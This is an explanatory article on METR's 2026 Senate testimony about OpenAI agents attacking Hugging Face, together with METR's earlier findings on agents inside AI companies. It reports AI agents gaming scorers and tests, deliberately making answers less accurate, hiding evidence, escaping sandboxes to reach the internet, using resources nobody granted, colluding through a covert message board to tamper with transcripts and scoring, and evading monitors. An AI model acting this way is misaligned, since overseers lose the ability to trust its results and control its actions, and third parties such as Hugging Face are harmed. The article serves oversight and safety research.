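# METR's 2026 Senate testimony on the OpenAI and Hugging Face AI agent incident

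## The testimony, METR and the terms needed to follow them

On 30 September 2026, Chris Painter testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI agents (AI models that work through a task by themselves) acting against their developers' intent. Painter is president of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. The Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census titled the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), covers three subjects: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, by agents from the AI company OpenAI; patterns in agent risk across the industry; and ways to anticipate future incidents. METR's page and the hearing notice, *Rogue AI* (Senate Homeland Security and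 Governmental Affairs Committee, 2026), both date the testimony to 30 September, though some listings say November.

### METR and its independence

METR studies the most advanced agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In September 2023 the team announced that it would become a separate organisation, and on 4 December it took its present name, according to METR's *Updates*.

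METR's early work measured what an AI agent can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research without human help. METR also drew up a scheme under which a developer would tighten its safeguards as tests showed its models growing more capable. Developers took up the idea, and by February 2025 METR could list safety policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

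More recently, METR has studied whether agents might do things no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them if they did. In January 2025 it argued that models can be dangerous before their public release, so testing them shortly before release is not enough. That argument looks stronger after July 2026, because the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing and one of the models involved was pre-release, according to an OpenAI statement in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

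Such work needs access that only the companies can give. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. With Anthropic's permission, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal system for monitoring agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has since started receiving "employee-like access" to the company, and METR will publish its risk assessments.

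METR is funded mainly by donations. It says it has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it turns down gifts from employees of the leading ones. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's share at about $17 million. Later supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In late 2025, METR was still seeking funding and estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026 (METR, 2025).

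METR does accept free use of the companies' models. Programs reach a model through an interface called an API, and developers normally charge for that use by the token, a small chunk of text. METR gets large numbers of tokens free. In a post about its own security, METR (2026) reported that a thief took one of its API keys in March 2026 and ran up about $600,000 of usage over three weeks. The developer had granted the credits for free, and METR said this was one reason it was slow to notice, because there was no natural ceiling on spending. The sum is what one free key allowed and may be well above what METR itself uses, but it is not a trivial gift to an organisation of METR's size.

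The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that refusing AI companies' money falls far short of making METR independent of them. Gyges says METR has too few staff, and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. In accounting, having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as a conflict of interest.

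Anthropic's definition of independence starts with the rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR's refusal of company money broadly fits that definition, but METR still depends on companies for access, and Gyges has a point about that. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an interviewee said that outside testers have to stay on the companies' "good side", and blamed short testing windows and limited API access on the same dependence. The terms of METR's later work at Anthropic also show the limits of refusing company money. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that this had happened.

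An organisation that fears losing access has a reason to go easy on a company, so METR's ties are a poor reason to suspect that Painter's testimony overstated what OpenAI's agents did, and a better reason to ask what METR did not get to see. METR also has an incentive to stress risks, since it describes its mission partly as supplying early warnings, and its donors presumably give with that in mind.

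### Painter and the form of the testimony

Painter's job is in policy. The staff biography, METR's *Chris Painter*, describes a president who leads the organisation's dealings with governments and AI companies, helped shape the companies' safety policies, and is trying to expand METR's outside risk assessments. Before METR, Painter was a fellow at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and worked on machine learning for medicine and biotechnology. Painter is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to CNAS's *Chris Painter*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names three researchers on the outside inquiry into the July attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Painter's testimony about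 the attack was therefore largely a presentation of colleagues' findings.

Written testimony is a statement that a witness prepares for a committee, which publishes it with the other papers of the hearing. It can run as long as the argument needs, with footnotes. The form hardly varies. Chris Meserole, the head of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, submitted a statement to a House subcommittee in June. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) begins much as Painter's testimony does, with greetings to the chairman and the ranking member (the senior member from the other party), thanks for the invitation, and a sentence on why the subject matters.

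The spoken statement is much shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who testified at the same hearing, links to his full written testimony in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) and then prints his "five minute talk". After the talks, witnesses answer senators' questions on the spot. A remark by Painter in a news report may therefore come from the hearing room and have no exact counterpart in the written testimony. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes several such spoken remarks.

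Testimony can inform a bill in Congress, but it has no legal force of its own. Some bills had already been proposed before the hearing. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes one that would allow federal authorities to halt AI models and another that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit to independent security audits. Courts can also bind companies. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, asking for an order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's computers.

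The hearing served to put facts and proposals on the public record. The subcommittee's chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had already opened an inquiry into the attack, as the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reported. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the attack the first that AI had conceived, designed and executed.

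### The basic terms

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent takes actions between receiving a request and replying. If a user asks why a program crashes, a chatbot writes an explanation, while an agent opens the files, changes a line, runs the program, reads the new error message and tries again, usually without anyone approving each step.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In MirrorCode, an evaluation METR runs with the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) estimates that some of the tasks current agents complete would take a human weeks. Tests like MirrorCode usually take place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. One example is a simulated computer with no internet connection, where an agent can delete every file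 without harming anyone.

The scorer is the program that checks whether an agent has passed a test. In many hacking tests, the proof of success is a "flag", a secret string of characters on the target machine, and the scorer checks whether the agent has submitted the right string. A scorer that checks only the string does not detect how the agent obtained it.

To find out how an agent got its flag, someone has to read the transcript, the record of the agent's actions and reasoning during a run. Two agents may submit the same flag, and only their transcripts will show that one solved the problem while the other found the answer in a file a tester had left behind. In the July evaluation, many agents worked hard to deceive the scorer about how they had got their flags. The effort was pointless because, as Platformer reported, the scorer did not check the transcripts.

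A transcript may include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. An agent fixing a program might write that the dates are in the wrong format and that it will correct them before running the tests again. This reasoning can be an investigator's best evidence of why an agent did something, if it is a reasonably accurate account of what produced the action. It is also hard to get, because developers may hide it from ordinary users. METR guards its access to hidden chains of thought as closely as its access to unreleased models.

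Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer or user did not intend. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to get a program through its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that anything passes. This satisfies the literal request but leaves the program broken. METR places such cases on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the limits the user had in mind, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deceptiveness covers lying to users and erasing evidence. An "agent incident" in Painter's title is a case of knowing overreach, deception or both.

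"Rogue", the word in the hearing's title, is more contentious. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but tends to obscure the real issues. METR does use the word, but in a narrow sense. A "rogue deployment" is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and one can check for that without deciding anything about the agents' internal states. But the objection also applies to METR's own scale of overreach, which depends on what an agent "knowingly" did. Much of the evidence for that has to come from the chain of thought.

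### Why a developer tests hacking ability

The plainest reason for a company to test whether its own models can break into computers is that other people will use models to do so. A developer that never measures this ability will learn about it only after someone has been harmed. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told the September hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system steered the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. In May 2026, attackers also made heavy use of agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses.

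Safety policies like those METR proposed also depend on measurement, since a company cannot match its safeguards to an ability it has not tested. Governments also want to know what models can do. Fortune (2026) reported that the head of the National Security Agency and the director of the CIA had both expressed grave concern about the hacking abilities of the latest models after Anthropic introduced its Mythos model.

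Useful hacking tests have become harder to build because many leading models now score highly on routine ones. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking", since developers may be training on the test if every model scores 95%. This pushes testers towards harder and more realistic tasks. They may also loosen a model's safeguards, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards in July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

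So the conditions that make a hacking test informative also make an escape from it more dangerous. After the attack, Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, asked what the risks are if such tests can't be set up any other way. METR reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Main dates in 2026

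- **19 May:** METR publishes its first Frontier Risk Report, on agents inside four AI companies.
- **26 June:** METR publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the attack.
- **9 to 13 July:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; TechSpot gives the dates from Hugging Face's reconstruction.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses the attack in a blog post, by Toner's dating.
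- **23 July:** Members of Congress propose an AI Kill Switch Act, Reuters reports.
- **28 July:** METR sets out how outside researchers could investigate such incidents.
- **Late August:** OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish their own analysis, according to Axios.
- **September:** Hawley opens an investigation, the Washington Examiner reports.
- **29 September:** Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sues OpenAI, according to Liu.
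- **30 September:** Painter testifies to the Senate subcommittee.
- **15 October:** Anthropic announces employee-like access for a METR team.
- **22 October:** METR publishes the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring.
- **5 November:** METR publishes its assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

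## What METR had found about AI agents at four companies before July 2026

Less than two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR published its first assessment of the agents that AI companies run internally. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Painter later drew on this work in the Senate.

METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a rogue deployment and whether it would survive once people responded. It divided the question into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

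### Access and its terms

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the work was progressing. METR assessed each company as a whole, whereas assessments usually cover one model at its public release. This fits METR's earlier argument that a model can be dangerous before its release.

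METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then chose which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report, although earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluations for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits after hearing their comments.

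The companies had no control over METR's conclusions, but they could limit the evidence it published by redacting or anonymising any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to the risk. It wrote that no unflagged redaction was important to its conclusions, which readers have to take on trust. Any company could also drop out silently before approving its material. METR acknowledged that, to protect its working relationships, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The published report is therefore probably milder than the full evidence, and it cannot be used to rank the four companies.

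Between February and April, METR (2026) also ran a separate survey, which did not target the four companies' staff, asking 349 technical workers how much AI tools added to their work. METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, its own staff and contacts, and X, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Depending on the question, the median respondent thought AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, and the median estimate for speed was three times as fast. There is good reason to doubt such answers, because people in an early 2025 METR study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

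The survey answers include cases in which an AI took harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence. METR did not have the capacity to analyse these cases, so the survey provides little information about misbehaviour.

### What the agents could do

By early 2026, agents were part of everyday work at these companies. Google reported using AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code", according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article that argues for mandatory outside assessments. The agents often had permissions similar to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of their actions.

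METR found that when the agents could easily check their own progress, as in rebuilding a program or searching software for weaknesses, they could finish projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task called for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. METR based this on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it about their own use of agents. One of the challenges was to hack METR's infrastructure.

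One small test showed the weakness in strategy. METR's researcher at Anthropic wrote 32 plans for defeating the company's monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by a careers nonprofit that quotes the full report at length. An agent that cannot recognise a good plan will presumably struggle to devise one. The same video describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 with which to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs.

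These results explain why an agent could be very good at breaking into a computer but bad at staying hidden afterwards. When an agent tries to break in, it quickly learns whether the attempt worked and can try again if it failed. Hiding from an investigator allows far fewer mistakes, and the agent may not find out when it has made one.

### The 44 incidents

For evidence of motive, METR looked mainly at what agents had already done. Its public tracker, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, listed 44 incidents. METR found 18 in its own tests of the companies' models. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of these arose in real use. Companies shared the other two anonymously.

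One of the cases involved an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company released only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic described the case in the model's system card, which reports the company's tests of the model. The model had accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a method that its instructions prohibited. Instead of reporting this, it worked out an answer separately and wrote in its reasoning that the final submission should not be too accurate. It also widened its margin of error so that the result would not look "implausibly tight", as *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* recounts.

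In another case, a model decided that a very hard cryptographic puzzle would be too difficult to solve and tried to trick the checking program instead. It designed the trick to delete itself afterwards in case anyone inspected the files. 80,000 Hours quotes Anthropic's finding that internal activity linked to "strategic manipulation" rose as the model cleaned up. Anthropic could still see what the model had done because deleting the trick did not delete the record of the run.

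METR also documented a less dramatic case that bears more directly on rogue deployments. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account the testers supplied, but the account had run out of credit. Opus acknowledged in its reasoning that the task called for GPT-3.5, but noted that the scorer checked only the outputs. It then searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. Agents often work with limited computing power, so running short during a task gives them an ordinary reason to take resources nobody granted them.

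The measurements of internal activity help show whether an agent knew it was overstepping. Anthropic looked inside the model for patterns associated with particular concepts, and found that those for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during the cover-ups, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. This is better evidence than the written reasoning alone, but it doesn't prove intent, since Anthropic also found that patterns related to rule-breaking sometimes made a forbidden action more likely and sometimes less likely.

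METR divides its overreach and deception scales into four tiers each, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the incidents within each tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents come from Claude Opus 4.7's own system card, so its scores could be biased, but any bias would move a case only within its tier.

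Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its transcript or other logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

That last finding is only partly reassuring, because METR's list includes only incidents that somebody noticed. An agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be on it. METR accepts that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

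The list also depends heavily on which companies publish. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. None comes from a Google or Meta document, although The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the incidents as coming from all the major AI companies. Anthropic's share is large mostly because it published detailed accounts of its models' failures.

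### How often agents cheated

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. METR words the finding more carefully, giving the figure as a minimum share of "apparently-successful" runs on tasks that would take a human many hours.

The 16% is therefore a share of apparent successes, not of all runs. If agents attempted such tasks 1,000 times and appeared to succeed 400 times, at least 64 of those successes would involve cheating, which is 6.4% of all runs. That count excludes failed attempts to cheat. The figure measures how far one can trust a pass mark on a long task, and it is a bad result because about one apparent success in six involved cheating.

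Other published rates count different things, and comparing them directly would be a mistake.

| Rate | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least 16% | Apparently successful runs on METR's long tasks | METR and *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* |
| About 80% | Opus 4.6's attempts at one programming task, made very hard; counts every attempt to cheat | 80,000 Hours, quoting METR |
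| 29% | Samples in which GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task | 80,000 Hours, quoting the model's system card |
| About 0.2% | Training episodes in which Mythos Preview expanded its own access after meeting a block | Anthropic |
| Under 0.01% | Mythos Preview's outputs in internal use that tried to get round a restriction | Anthropic |

The high figures come from tasks that were very hard or impossible, where an honest agent would often have had to report failure. 80,000 Hours attributes the cheating to how developers train models. A model earns a reward when it appears to have solved a problem, so training also rewards cheating that goes unnoticed, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. Cheating gets harder to prevent as tasks become harder to check.

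Neither the 44 incidents nor the 16% gives a rate for ordinary use. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and listed only the 18 it thought most interesting after a quick review. Its public cases include only those that a company chose to describe in enough detail. Nobody knows how many runs passed without an incident, so nobody can calculate a rate from the 44.

Anthropic's figures for internal use are closer to what is needed, and they are very low. Its monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of outputs from early versions of Mythos Preview, and no clear case in the final version. But these rates cover only detected misbehaviour, and the rate per task would be higher because a long task can involve many outputs. With heavy use, even tiny rates lead to incidents, and Anthropic counted a few dozen significant ones inside the company, nearly all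 with early versions. METR's tracker has 13 cases from the model's system card, so it probably lists only a minority of the incidents even for the best-documented model.

Anthropic ran safety tests on Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent. The tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which was found only by monitoring the model's later use inside the company. Anthropic gave several reasons: the worst behaviour was rare, the tests could not easily imitate very long sessions, and the short testing period led testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

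METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. Anthropic similarly concluded that Mythos Preview was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. An agent can still do serious damage without a hidden goal.

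### Whether safeguards would have stopped them

The companies' main safeguard was to have AI models monitor the agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which reviews an agent's session after it ends and passes suspicious cases to people. This review can reveal what an agent did, but it comes too late to stop the agent. Across the companies, METR found that monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that an attacker could disable or fool them.

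The best evidence for that weakness comes from METR's three-week test at Anthropic, in which the researcher David Rein played a hostile AI model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic fixed at least one of the flaws within a day of its discovery.

Rein could plan in private, which was a large advantage over an agent whose chain of thought a monitor can read. METR judged that monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitoring, even though a human had done so.

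This argument depends on agents having to write down their plans, and METR had fairly strong grounds for thinking they did. The design of each company's most capable model ruled out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without a chain of thought, and METR also measured how the models performed on four benchmarks without reasoning. But an agent can write out its reasoning and omit the incriminating part. In one test, Anthropic instructed models to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read their reasoning. Mythos Preview succeeded roughly 4% to 5% of the time, compared with between 0% and 3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the gap at higher reasoning budgets to Mythos Preview's tendency not to mention the side task in its reasoning.

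Rein's exercise also took place at only one company, and nobody ran an equivalent test at Google, Meta or OpenAI for this report. Much less evidence therefore supports the finding on opportunity at those three.

### How far a rogue deployment could have got

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust.

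"Small" here means that an agent could take about as much computing power as the employee it worked for could use, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight, according to 80,000 Hours. Stealing the model itself would have been harder, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people must approve access to the files that make up a model.

To keep the deployment going, the agents would have to avoid writing anything incriminating in their reasoning, keep their passwords working and set up backup copies. If anyone grew suspicious, the transcripts, billing records and network logs would all have to agree with each other. Rein estimated that a misaligned model doing anything substantial at Anthropic would be caught within days, or weeks at most. METR judged that agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, and that no deployment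 would survive a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down.

Some accounts of the report put the danger more strongly than METR did. 80,000 Hours told its audience that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity to run small deployments in pursuit of their own goals, while METR said they "plausibly" did. METR's qualifier is warranted because nobody had observed a rogue deployment, and the misbehaviour it documented was mostly aimed at finishing assigned tasks.

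The reassuring half of the conclusion is also conditional. It assumes that somebody notices the deployment and that the company then treats it as urgent. An agent with poor stealth is easy to catch only if someone is looking. METR wrote in May that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months, and it tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

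## How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026

A week before METR published its warning about rogue deployments on 19 May, an agent in training at OpenAI left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Over the next two months, OpenAI's agents used such notes to work together, and in July about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Researchers from METR and Redwood Research based it on messages and transcripts that OpenAI gave them. It focuses on 7 to 13 July. Almost all the evidence about the months before and the days after comes from OpenAI.

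### Message boards before July

The trouble began with training tasks that agents had no proper way to finish. The training run started on 7 May, according to the blogger Willison, who cites a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that agents could install. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

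On 12 May, an agent in another run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and wrote a note into Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and write their own. By 26 May, agents had used information on the message board to help find a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory.

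OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

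Heavy use by agents took Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI found the break-in on 5 July and switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, which wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI closed the security holes it knew about and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. But it had trained the model that would drive the attack while agents had both the board and a way onto the internet, and wiping the board did not change that model.

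OpenAI's later review found that training had encouraged some of this behaviour. The company trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they continued to do so when they did not have it. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

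Training also rewarded break-ins. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the testing set-up, copied the original into its answer and received a reward.

### The test and the models

ExploitGym measures how well a model can hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, and the agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag. The instructions warned agents that they would fail if they used any other approach.

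Some of the tasks are impossible, because a real vulnerability does not always give an attacker a way to reach the flag, and it can be hard to tell in advance whether it will. One agent, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had to use a bug that affected only data the program later discarded, so it could not have retrieved the flag that way.

According to METR, ExploitGym's designers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible in this sense. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) before the incident. If the designers are right, models have produced correct flags for at least 70 tasks where the intended route does not work. Some of those models may have cheated, or the designers' estimate may be too high. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the July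 message board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

Agents rarely gave up on such tasks. OpenAI had given some of them budgets large enough to run for days, and agents that could reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. The type of test also led them to Artifactory, since an agent stuck on a piece of software will often look for other versions of it.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model is comparable in scale to Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. On 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack, it called the research model a "pre-release model". A week later it added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

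Both models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover this evaluation. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but in June its staff received an alert about similar behaviour and let the evaluation run.

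### 7 and 8 July: isolated agents find one another

OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July and began launching tens of thousands of agents. It intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox. But the agents installed software from the same copy of Artifactory, which did not separate its users' activity, so an agent could see traces of the others.

Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents found a new way to reach the internet. By 17:00, a few were exchanging messages through Artifactory. At about 23:00, the agent PHASEONE10841, which did not know about those messages, started the message board that most agents came to use. It had been probing Artifactory for seven hours, hoping to cheat, and had decided that its task was impossible. It could see that many other agents were at work, so it left a message saying that its bug had "no consumer" and asking for ideas.

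Other agents soon found the message and worked out how to reply. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 apparently did not realise it had started this, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board by the end of 13 July. They sent over 70,000 messages and files. METR identified roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Agents had to break the files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them.

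### The check that the scorer never made

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that agents could work out the flag for any task from public information, without hacking the target. Another agent later confirmed this by comparing a calculated flag with a real one. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says that the agents had a "universal cheat" within four hours.

They could have submitted those flags and passed. OpenAI has confirmed that its scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a test where an agent must also use the intended vulnerability to get the flag. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them if the flag had come from anywhere else. They were wrong about OpenAI's version of the test, but their belief was reasonable because the paper and their own instructions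 agreed.

Most of what the agents did over the next few days followed from this mistake. They already had answers but thought they could not use them, so they looked for ways to make a flag seem honestly earned. Agents that had seen the calculated flag for their own task described themselves as "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would find the flag in their transcripts. Some warned new agents not to look at their own flags.

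If the agents had known how the scorer worked, many would probably have submitted the calculated flags and finished on the first night. Hugging Face might not have been attacked, and OpenAI would have had excellent but meaningless test results.

### 9 July: a coordinator and a division of labour

On the morning of 9 July, agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. The application ran CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The break-in gave the agents freer access to the internet, and they later used the application as a base for the attack. Modal has said that the break-in did not compromise its own platform.

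Around the same time, a new agent appeared on the board with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], with part of the name redacted. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research.

PHASEONE[big] began assigning three kinds of work to other agents. Some tried to replace the target programs with versions that an agent could exploit, some worked on altering transcripts, and others worked on tampering with the scoring process. These projects accounted for most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack began.

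METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, so it was hardly in command. It was still influential, because the agents it chose often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

The agents made up working rules as they went. An agent could "own" a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. The teammate checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected, for which the owner later thanked it.

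The rules did not always work well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent an instruction. METR counted 429 signed messages, but also found an agent that acted on one without checking the signature.

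METR believes that the agents together reached some results that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even with much more time. For example, the group built easier versions of many target programs, though METR never saw it get one into use. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and worries that the model made the agents' teamwork sound more impressive than it was.

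### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments required an agent to risk its own result. Agents could not normally watch the scorer, because it ran only after they had submitted an answer and shut down. An agent called 49903 proposed leaving behind a small program that would send information to the board when the scorer ran. The agent that left the program would gain nothing, and could fail if the program had a fault.

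Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it, and a few showed that it worked. But agent 49903 decided that the risk was too high for the likely benefit in its own run, and deleted its program minutes before submitting.

PHASEONE[big] later took up the project and told other agents to recruit volunteers with little budget left. Early on 11 July, one volunteer, with technical help from several other agents, sent back only part of the command that started the scorer.

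Other experiments endangered the whole run. Agents volunteered to bring down their own target programs, hoping that an easier version would load instead. If it did not, they could not restore the original. The agent authorising one such test told the volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent, 53927, agreed to try something that might permanently crash its sandbox and promised to report the result, but never did. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

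Recruiters could be pushy. When an agent called KAM1196A tried to put off a test it had agreed to, another agent told it that the information would save "hundreds" and asked it to honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that continuity and fairness were reasons to go ahead. It apparently decided to go ahead.

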